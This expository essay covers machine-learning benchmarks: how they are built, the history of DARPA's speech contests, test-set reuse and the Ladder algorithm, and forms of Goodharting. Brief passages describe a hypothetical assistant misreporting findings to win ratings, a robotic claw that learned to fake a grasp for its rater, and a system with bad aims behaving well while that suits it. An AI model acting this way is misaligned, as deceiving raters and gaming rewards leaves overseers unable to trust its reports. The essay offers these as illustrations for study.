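# Benchmark-driven progress in machine learning and the neglect of problems without benchmarks

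## What is a benchmark, and which problems lack one?

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers compare their methods mostly by benchmarks, which are shared tests with an agreed way of scoring. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the custom of accepting a new method largely because it beats the best existing score. But some problems have no agreed score, including two that matter for the safety of AI systems: understanding what a system is computing and working out what people want from it. Researchers may neglect such problems because nobody can score them.

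### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a conservation group wants a program to perform one task, naming the animal in a photograph. The group gathers 10,000 photographs and asks biologists to label each one with its species. The labelled photographs are the dataset, and the biologists' labels are the ground truth, the answers that count as correct when a program is scored. The group gives 8,000 labelled photographs to anyone who wants to train a program and keeps back the other 2,000 as the held-out test set. No program may learn from the test set, for the same reason that a teacher doesn't hand out the exam beforehand. The metric is the rule that turns a program's answers into a score. Here it is accuracy, the share of the 2,000 animals the program names correctly. If the group publishes everyone's scores in ranked order, that list is a leaderboard.

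In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues add the condition that a community of researchers must adopt a dataset and metric as its common way of comparing methods before they count as a benchmark. A test that one laboratory writes and runs on its own models does not qualify.

The arithmetic is simple. For a program f and n test photographs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the measured error is

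R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A program that misnames 300 of the 2,000 animals has an error of 0.15, or an accuracy of 85%. What the group would like to know is the expected error, the average over all the photographs that might have landed in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions under which the measured figure is a fair estimate of it: the test photographs played no part in building the program, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. With 2,000 photographs, chance alone can move an 85% score by about a point and a half either way.

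All of this concerns photographs like the ones in the test. The group cares about the animals that will walk past its cameras, and for that the score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its users take it to measure, and it can be poor even when the scores are calculated correctly. ImageNet, the collection of labelled web photographs behind the best-known image benchmark, has 1,000 categories, and the textbook chapter *Datasets* points out that 118 of them are dog breeds. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) reviewed the 269 wild-animal categories with expert ecologists. ImageNet has a category for only one of the world's roughly sixty eagle species, the bald eagle. Of the 25 bird categories that name a single species, 60% are for birds that occur in the United States, which is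 home to 8.4% of the world's bird species. A high score on those pictures is decent evidence that a model can name American birds but weak evidence that it can name Kenyan ones, and adding more test photographs of the same sort would not help.

Benchmarks are also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people compete to raise it. Goodharting is raising the proxy without improving what it stands for, as when a program meant to recognize lions learns to spot the safari company's logo in the corner of every lion picture.

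### Alignment, transparency and value clarification

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what the people it serves intend. The researcher Paul Christiano gave nearly this definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, by Tallinn and Ngo, adopts his definition and explains that an aligned system need not be right about what the person wants or succeed in doing it. For example, an assistant that tries to sort a biologist's photographs as the biologist would wish, but confuses two kinds of ferret, is aligned but inaccurate. If it can tell the ferrets apart but falsely reports the rare kind because exciting finds earn it better ratings, it is misaligned despite its skill. A test that measures only accuracy would not reliably distinguish these two cases.

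Transparency here means people's ability to understand what a model computes and why it acts as it does. In corporate reports and legislation, the word usually refers to disclosure, such as a company publishing what data it used or how it tests its products. A company could publish every number inside its model without making the model any easier to understand. Interpretability research seeks this understanding by studying a model's internal workings. Been Kim, in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, illustrates the gap in understanding with a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can explain the move at length in retrospect, but they do not know how to generalise it. Understanding matters more for alignment than for Go, because a system with bad aims may behave exactly like one with good aims for as long as good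 behaviour serves its aims, and interpretability tools might distinguish the two.

Value clarification means establishing what people want, or would want on reflection, precisely enough to train or judge a system by it. Christiano's definition leaves open what people want. Tallinn and Ngo quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible meanings of "what the human wants": instructions, intentions, the preferences a person's choices reveal, the preferences the person would have if better informed, interests, and values. These can conflict, as when someone who intends to give up smoking asks for a cigarette.

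### Three ways to lack a benchmark

Problems go without benchmarks for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help.

Some problems lack a benchmark because nobody has built one yet. This was true of face recognition before 1993, when the FERET programme in the United States set out to create a common database and testing protocol. Algorithms already existed, but according to the programme's own later account, cited by Raji and colleagues, only a few had results on shared images, so nobody could make an informed comparison. Building a benchmark required money and clerical labour, but nothing about the problem itself prevented it, since each photograph showed a person whose identity somebody knew and a match was either right or wrong.

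In other cases, the answers exist but people disagree about the metric. General-purpose language models face dozens of tests, each with its own answer key, and customers want to know which model is best overall. Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this as a voting problem, with tests as voters, and voting theory has no perfect way to combine rankings. Suppose the metric is average rank, and model A beats model B at arithmetic and coding but loses at translation. A leads, 1.33 to 1.67. Then two weak models are added that rank below both at arithmetic and coding but between B and A at translation. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B leads even though neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way. Averaging raw scores avoids this flaw, but someone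 then has to decide how many points of translation are worth one point of arithmetic, which more data can't settle.

The hardest problems to benchmark are those with no ground truth to score against. One example is what a person would want for their old age if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought about it for years. Researchers can record what the person chooses today, but *Justice After Identity* (2026) counts such choices only as evidence about alignment, not as its final standard, since they may contradict one another, rest on misinformation or shift with the framing of the question. A believer in objective moral facts would reply that a right answer still exists, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that on this view alignment becomes a matter of estimating it. This reply changes little for building a test, because a test needs the answers written down and nobody has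 them.

Real problems do not always fit into one of these categories. Even when the task is to name the object in a photograph, the ground truth can be unclear. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet images that researchers use for scoring, and repeatedly had to revise their guidelines during the project over questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images had more than one correct label. Transparency is even harder to categorize, because researchers can inspect all the numbers inside a model but have not agreed on what would show that somebody had understood them.

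### Where human answers run out

People supply the labels in a dataset, and engineers write the formal rules that define success. Both work well as long as people know better than the system, but they begin to fail when the system is meant to do better than people.

Luccioni and Rolnick looked at the 50 test pictures that ImageNet labels as the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, and found that only two show that species. Almost all the others show pet ferrets, photographed indoors. A program that named every animal correctly would score about 4% on those pictures, while one that called every animal a black-footed ferret would score 100%. Wrong labels matter little when programs are poor, because they lower every program's score by a few points, but they can determine which program ranks first when the programs are more accurate than the labellers.

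This has already happened to the test as a whole. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 ImageNet pictures that 66 image classifiers all get wrong, which ought to be the hard ones. Of those that human relabellers could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the pictures. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what a builder of hard tests is looking for.

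The same pattern appears in physics, at a much higher level of skill. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks built largely from textbook and examination-style problems, 148 of the 152 apparent failures were faults in the test or its grading, and four were the model's. Some faults were trivial, such as a grading program that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Others were defective questions or wrong reference solutions. The proportion does not describe the benchmarks in general, because the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed every time, where such faults are concentrated. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *TheoPhysEval*, which used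 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then discovered that the specialists had made subtle errors. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

A system pursues what its written specification contains rather than what the writer had in mind. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* gives the example of a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. Killing the patient would satisfy that specification. The writer could add clauses to rule this out, but can only exclude strategies that come to mind, and a system more inventive than the writer will find others. Much more modest goals are also hard to state formally. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, gives the example of wanting self-driving cars to drive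 "safely and smoothly", which any passenger understands but which is not easy to translate into machine language.

Engineers can avoid writing the rule by letting the system learn from people, and Tallinn and Ngo examine the limits of this approach. Learning from demonstrations requires a person who can do the task reasonably well, while learning from people's judgments only requires someone who can recognise when it is done well. For example, a person who couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one. But the judgments have to be accurate. In one experiment, a person rewarded a robotic claw for grasping a ball, and the system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

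Developers can still score a system that surpasses them when fixed rules, rather than anyone's opinion, determine the result. A chess program far stronger than any grandmaster still wins or loses its games, and a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician would have found. Where no outside check is available, developers can use one model to grade another. Hardt warns that model judges are biased in their own favour, and that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

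### Three claims, not one

The suspicion that unscored problems suffer for being unscored runs together three claims that can come apart:

1. Problems without an agreed score get less effort, in people, money and attention, than comparably important problems that have one.
2. They progress more slowly.
3. The missing score is the cause.

Each of these claims needs its own test, given below. Effort is the easiest to measure, though the result depends on which problems one treats as comparable. Slow progress is harder to establish because people usually judge progress by benchmark scores, and a field without scores may have made progress that no graph shows. The causal claim is the hardest to establish. A problem might lack a benchmark and be neglected because it is hard, or because no company expects to profit from it, and in either case a new benchmark would change little. Causation may also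 run the other way, since a field that attracts many people will eventually build a benchmark.

Theoretical physics illustrates the difficulty. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a physicist's work, after somebody has picked a question worth asking. Chandra and colleagues found the best AI system nearly perfect at the calculations. In their experience, current systems are much weaker at choosing problems and tend to fix on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, though the researchers say they cannot quantify this impression. We would expect this gap if skills without benchmarks are neglected, but it would also appear if choosing good questions were simply harder, with or without a benchmark.

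## How did benchmarks come to run machine learning, and why did they work?

Speech recognition lost most of its American funding when nobody could show progress, and regained it once researchers agreed to let an outsider score their systems. Its history is therefore a good place to look for evidence that research on a problem slows when there is no way to score it. The new arrangement, called the common task framework, was an open competition on a shared task, with public training data, hidden test data and automatic scoring. Over the next twenty-five years it spread to the rest of machine learning. Benchmark rankings have mostly held up on fresh data, even though statistical theory gives good reasons to expect them to become unreliable once thousands of researchers test on the same public data.

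### A field without a score

Shared test data are older than the framework. In the early 1960s, Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Laboratories asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tried other people's methods on the data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that one method, whose inventors had claimed 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, managed 19.6%. Highleyman then offered copies of the cards to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which is probably the first documented use of a held-out test set. But no funder required such comparisons, and Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarks as dormant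 through the 1970s.

Speech recognition had nothing comparable when John Pierce attacked it in 1969. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had supervised the team that developed the transistor and chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and said its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that a researcher would build an elaborate system, it would fail for reasons nobody could identify, and the next researcher would start again from nothing. "No simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained," he wrote. Pierce also thought that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's command of the language,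 which implied that engineers should wait for the science.

Funders listened, and Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the researcher who led IBM's work on speech, reports that most other American companies and academics either left the field or retreated to very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known person. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) dates the funding drought from 1970 to 1986, interrupted by a single programme between 1972 and 1975.

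Jelinek's group at IBM continued its work and got around Pierce's objection by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test recordings, using a metric that a computer could calculate. Even when an idea failed, researchers had a score to beat with the next one, whether or not they understood why it had failed.

### DARPA's competitions

In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a small budget for speech recognition and sceptical superiors. According to Koch and Peterson, he proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the competitions. Liberman gives Wayne more of the credit and traces part of the idea to IBM, where Jelinek had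 been trying to cut costs by sharing dictionaries and texts with outsiders.

A computer can easily score a transcript. The usual metric, word error rate, is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" and the program drops "an" and writes "rug" for "rag", it has made two errors in ten words, or 20%. Every error counts the same, so dropping "don't" raises the rate no more than dropping "an", even though dropping "don't" reverses the request.

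The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on rules that experts had written. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, such as the sounds a speaker intends, each producing audio with a certain probability. BBN's engineers estimated those probabilities from recordings, and the program chose the words most likely to have produced the audio. BBN's system won narrowly, to general surprise. The result could have been a fluke, so Wayne invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

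Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and the two historians attribute this mainly to slow computers and a shortage of digital recordings. Faster machines would presumably have helped statistical recognisers even without the contest. But the contest settled a two-decade argument in two years, in a form that a funder with no training in linguistics could follow.

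DARPA also paid for data, including TIMIT, a speech collection made with Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A prototype appeared on CD-ROM in 1988. According to *Datasets*, 630 speakers, most of them Texas Instruments employees, each read ten sentences, producing about five hours of speech that came already divided into training and test sets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that did not compete, prepared test sets and did the scoring.

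Neither side liked the arrangement at first. According to Orr and Kang, officials at other agencies repeated Pierce's line about water and gasoline, and researchers complained of being back in first grade. The complaints faded as the researchers found uses for the scores. People who had objected to two official tests a year began testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding. A team could now try a small change, keep it if the error fell, and read in the winners' reports what had worked elsewhere.

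In Liberman's account, many small improvements accumulated over the next two decades, without any major breakthrough, until speech recognition and machine translation were usable in many applications. The annual scores helped to sustain funding during the long period when there was no product to show. DARPA extended the method to translation, text retrieval and summarisation. This is decent evidence that a score can bring effort to a neglected problem, since funding returned soon after scoring began and Pierce's other objections still stood. It is weaker evidence that scoring caused the technical progress, because computers and data improved throughout the same period.

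### What the score replaced

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI and analysed 90,000 papers. They distinguish two ways a science can decide what counts as an advance. In what they call organic evaluation, reviewers and readers weigh a claim by many standards, such as novelty, simplicity, cost and explanatory power, and a judgment forms over years as other scientists build on the work or ignore it. Formal evaluation uses one or two measurable standards and gives an answer immediately, but someone has to choose those standards, as DARPA did in speech recognition.

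Whatever their costs, benchmark scores replaced a way of judging AI research that was considerably worse than careful peer review. Organic evaluation has served other sciences well, but it worked badly in early AI, partly because the field's founders disagreed about what they were trying to build. John McCarthy wanted machines that reasoned by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many small specialised parts, and neither accepted the other's results as evidence. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking simulated blocks, which had little value in themselves and rarely led to anything larger. DARPA funded the work anyway, under a policy of funding people instead of projects. Some of its managers could not assess the work technically, and according to a history DARPA commissioned, they judged presentations by "atmosphere, body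 language, perspiration, and nervousness".

The same change reached academic publishing a little later. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to rate papers from their own school of thought highly and papers from rival schools poorly. Researchers also tended to declare a problem solved at the end of each grant and propose a harder one for the next. By 1988 the field had declared the analysis of sentence structure solved, so Church was nervous about presenting a program that only labelled words by part of speech. But the audience was pleased to see something that worked. Evaluation sections went from unusual in the early 1990s to standard ten years later.

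The statistician David Donoho made the best-known case for the framework in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). He calls it, together with a culture that values prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He argues that it turns research into a routine that almost anyone can join, because the organisers have already defined the problem and what counts as solving it. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), he adds that the score is not enough by itself. Researchers also share their data and code, so anyone can rerun the latest best method and try to beat it the same day.

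The Netflix Prize shows both how well this works and what it leaves out. In 2006 the company, which then rented DVDs by post, released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. *Datasets* counts 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams, which needed no knowledge of films to compete. The most useful result was evidence that matrix factorization beat the usual approach of finding customers with similar tastes. Matrix factorization describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations by 1998, but nobody knew it was better until the leaderboard showed it. Netflix never adopted the winning entry, a combination of 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering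 work.

### From MNIST to AlexNet

Computer vision researchers took up the habit without an agency imposing it. MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Its creators built it from government data whose training digits came from census employees and whose test digits came from high-school students. They mixed the two groups so that differences in handwriting between them would not lower a program's score. This made comparisons between programs cleaner but removed a difficulty that any digit reader would meet in use.

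One of the creators, Yann LeCun, kept a leaderboard on his personal website. In February 1999 its error rates ranged from 12% for the simplest method to 0.7% for a group of neural networks, programs made of layers of simple numerical units whose connections adjust during training. Support vector machines, a rival method with a tidier mathematical theory, had reached 0.8%. Because the error rates were so close, many researchers preferred the method with the tidier theory, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. The best programs now reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, or some 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits.

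The two methods no longer performed similarly on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark. Its creators collected photographs from search engines and Flickr, and about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the labels. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used more than a million of the pictures. Its main metric was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, later called AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

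AlexNet's design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989. Koch and Peterson stress how much larger AlexNet was, with 60 million adjustable numbers against roughly 10,000. Krizhevsky could train a network of that size because graphics chips, made for video games, perform many small calculations at once, and because ImageNet supplied enough pictures to learn from. AlexNet's eleven-point lead persuaded people who had remained unconvinced after twenty years of argument. Publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while those on competing methods stayed flat even as the field grew, a narrowing that has its own drawbacks.

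The two benchmarks led researchers toward different methods. MNIST results were valid for digits, but a comparison on 60,000 small images could not show which method would gain more from a million large ones. For about a decade, much of the field treated the results as if they did show this.

### Why reusing a test set should ruin it

Researchers put test sets on the internet and use them for years, despite the textbook advice to keep a test set hidden and use it only once, at the end. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, has 10,000 test images, and Hardt reports that more than 15,000 papers include results on it. Each of those papers may have involved hundreds of unpublished trials.

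Testing many models is fairly harmless if the researcher fixes them all in advance. For a single model and n test examples, the probability that the measured error is off by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). With k models there are k chances to go wrong, so the probability that any of them is off by more than t is at most 2k·exp(−2nt²). Setting t to

√(log k / n)

makes that probability no more than 2/k. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, t is 0.026. Except with a probability of 0.2%, then, every one of the thousand scores is within 2.6 points of the truth. Because k enters only through its logarithm, going from a thousand models to a million widens the margin to just 3.7 points.

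The calculation fails when the researcher looks at a score before building the next model, since the new model then depends on the test set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, starts from the familiar version of the danger, a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until some colour passes by luck. Choosing each test in the light of the last result is worse, because luck accumulates. In the worst case the error grows like

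√(k / n)

which for the same thousand models is 0.32, or 32 points, up to a constant factor.

A contestant who knows nothing can produce an error of this kind. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the contestant submits 1,000 files of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take half a point. The contestant keeps the files that scored above 50%, reverses every answer in the files that scored below, and then answers each question by majority vote across all the files. After the reversals, each file beats chance by an average of 0.4 of a point, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 60%. On new questions, the same procedure would score 50%. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack like this in 2015. Honest researchers do something similar but milder whenever they keep a change because it raised the test score.

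### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy was to limit what a contestant can learn from each submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows.

1. The host of the contest chooses a margin, say two points of error.
2. A contestant submits a model, and the host privately computes its error on the hidden test set.
3. If that error beats the best published figure by more than the margin, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it as the new best.
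4. Otherwise the host shows the old best figure again, and the contestant learns only that the model was not a clear improvement.

If the best published error is 20%, for example, a model with an error of 18.5% leaves the board unchanged, while one with 17.6% moves it to 18%. When a contestant submits random answers, the first file puts 50% on the board. The others differ from that by a point or so, so the board almost certainly never moves again, and the contestant can't tell which files to keep and which to reverse.

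The proof depends on how rarely the board can move. Errors lie between 0 and 100%, and each change lowers the published figure by at least the margin, so with a two-point margin there can be at most fifty changes however many models people submit. A complete record of the feedback is then just a short list of which submissions moved the board and to what figure. There are far fewer such lists than there are ways for a thousand detailed scores to come out, and so far fewer ways in which a model could have come to depend on the test set. A wide margin reduces the number of possible lists but makes the published figure coarser. The best compromise, as *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives it, keeps the error of the published best to about

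(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

up to a constant. The table compares the three formulas for a test set of 10,000 examples, leaving out the constants.

| Models tested | Fixed in advance | Ladder | Worst case with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 12 points | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 3.0 points | 12 points | 100 points |

For a handful of models, the Ladder's guarantee is the weaker of the two, and it becomes useful only as submissions accumulate. Even then, twelve points is more than the gap between AlexNet and its nearest rival. The theorem shows that a reused test set can keep some of its value, but it does not explain why anyone could trust a one-point improvement on ImageNet, where researchers could see every score in full.

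### What happened on fresh test sets

Researchers can check directly whether reuse has made a test set unreliable by building a new one. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran many published models on both the old and the new pictures. If years of reuse had caused as much overfitting as theory allows, accuracy on the new pictures should have dropped most for the newest models, since their designers had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old ones.

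Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which *Datasets* equates to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the newest models did not lose the most accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least, and each one-point gain on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent progress came from adapting to the test. Recht and the others concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, despite their care in copying the procedure.

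MNIST allowed a cleaner check. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits, but researchers used only 10,000, and the other 50,000 went missing. In 2019, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the missing digits by working out how the creators had processed the government's images. This produced a large test set from the original source that nobody had competed on for two decades. The error rates on it differed slightly from the published ones, and the ranking of methods remained broadly reliable.

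These studies cover only a few benchmarks, all of them using images. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked at more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Throughout a contest, Kaggle shows a public ranking based on one set of hidden data, then decides the winner on another set that it uses only once. If contestants had been fitting their models to the public ranking, their scores should have dropped on the final data. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting, across many kinds of data, metric and model. Kaggle contestants have a stronger incentive than most academics to raise their public scores, because there is often prize money, but they have only months to do it, while researchers spent a decade on ImageNet.

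Moritz Hardt's group then asked how different a dataset could be before the ranking changed. They built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size and number of categories but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the experiment. People had checked ImageNet's pictures one by one, but the researchers took ImageNot's from a noisy crawl of the web, selecting them only by whether the surrounding text resembled the category name. When they trained the best-known designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by the same relative amount.

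Hardt concludes from this work that machine learning benchmarks reliably rank models, but that the scores do not carry over even to a similar dataset. A model that identifies 95% of objects in one collection of pictures may not do so in another, although a design that beats a rival on the first collection will often beat it on the second. A ranking is enough for an engineer choosing which design to train on a company's own data, but not for someone deciding whether a system makes few enough mistakes to use.

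The evidence that rankings carry over to new datasets has limits. ImageNot has as many pictures as ImageNet, so it could not have exposed the kind of mistake that MNIST led to, where the ranking changed with the amount of data. The studies also compare designs from several years, often with wide gaps between their scores, so the findings may not hold for neighbours on a leaderboard. *Datasets* notes that researchers rarely test whether a small lead could be due to chance, and cites a 2021 analysis arguing that many claims to a new best score fail such a test.

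### Why the rankings survive

One explanation is what *Datasets* calls the leaderboard principle. Journals and conferences favour results that clearly beat the previous best, so researchers build on the clear winners and ignore the rest, and the community as a whole behaves somewhat like the Ladder. The resemblance is imperfect because a host who runs the Ladder hides the scores of failed submissions, while a researcher with a public test set sees them all and may learn from them. The explanation works only if what researchers learn from their own near-misses matters much less than what they learn from published successes.

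Yadav and Bottou emphasise a simpler reason, that competing models are tested on the same examples. Suppose two models score 80% and 81% on 10,000 pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, chance alone would typically move the gap between them by about 0.6 of a point, and a one-point lead would mean little. But real models tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. If exactly one model is right on only 5% of the pictures, the gap depends on those 500 alone, and chance typically moves it by about 0.2 of a point, so a one-point lead is fairly secure. Similarly, harder pictures do less harm to a ranking because they lower both models' scores together.

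Labelling errors can cancel out in the same way. If a tenth of a test's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a model that is truly 90% accurate will measure 82%, and one that is truly 80% accurate will measure 74%. Both figures are too low, but the better model still ranks first. The institute's researchers also proved that someone building a benchmark with unreliable labellers does best to collect one label for each example rather than several. None of this helps when the errors follow a pattern that some models share, as with ImageNet's mislabelled ferrets.

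Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they worked mostly by luck. Part of the luck was that everyone who competed on ImageNet trained on the same pictures, so a better score usually meant a better method. Companies now train language models on their own collections of web text, so a higher score may only mean that a model has seen more material like the test.

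## How does competition for a score make the score misleading?

Rankings on image benchmarks remained largely reliable through a decade of open competition. Benchmarks for language models have fared worse. On the most closely watched leaderboard, companies could test dozens of versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In 2026 OpenAI gave up on the main coding benchmark, partly because models had seen its answers. These failures have different causes, so fixing one often doesn't help with another.

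### Four kinds of Goodharting

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can stop tracking its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodharting happens even when the test is sound and everyone is honest. Every score is partly luck, so anyone who picks the highest score is partly picking luck. Suppose 100 teams enter a contest and each score is the sum of two independent parts:

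score = true quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Since quality and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of that score, so the winner's expected quality is only about 1.8. The best entry has a quality of about 2.5, but it often loses to a luckier one.

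For other spreads, the winner's expected quality is its score multiplied by

σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))

Anyone who knows the two spreads can correct for the bias by shrinking every score by this factor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore treats regressional Goodharting as probably the easiest kind to overcome. The formula also helps explain why ImageNet-era rankings held up. With 10,000 test pictures, luck moves a score by about 0.4 points, while designs from different years differed by many points, so the factor was close to 1. The factor falls to one half when the true differences between the leading models are as small as the differences due to luck.

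With bell curves, expected quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast. The problem can be worse than that. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, raising the score further can become useless for the real goal, or even harmful. For example, a bug might make a grading program give full marks to blank answers. With enough entries, the top of the leaderboard would fill up with those that triggered the bug.

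In extremal Goodharting, the proxy tracks the goal over the observed range but not beyond it. A faulty answer key can cause this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical reference answers. A model that solved all 99 correctly would score about 84%. Well below that level, a higher score is decent evidence of better physics, but a model can rise above it only by matching the key's mistakes.

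Causal Goodharting happens when somebody raises the score without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of pupils whose results on two tests are correlated, partly because both depend on general test-taking skills. If a teacher drills the pupils in those skills, the results will probably be less closely correlated afterwards, because the drilling has changed something that linked them.

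The adversarial kind involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. AI companies have a similar incentive when a high rank brings publicity. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and people who tried the public model were puzzled by its high rank. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation from the news site TechCrunch, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

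A larger test set makes scores depend less on luck, which reduces regressional Goodharting. It does little about errors in the answer key, models trained specifically to do well on the test, or companies that submit one model for testing and release another.

### What changed with language models

Outsiders generally don't know what text companies use to train language models. It may include parts of the test, a problem researchers call contamination.

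Research cited in *BAITBENCH* (2026) shows that searching the training text for test questions and deleting exact matches is not enough to keep test material out. This filter misses paraphrased questions, and it can also miss test material that enters through other datasets built from the benchmark.

A company can also raise its model's score without any leak, by training the model on many questions of the same type as the test. Hardt, in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares such a model to a weak student who crammed for the exam and beat a better one who had not. He proposes fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same practice data before the test. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 65%, but after both train on the same 5,000 practice questions, A scores 74% and B 78%. A's original lead came from preparation, and B is the better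 model to build on.

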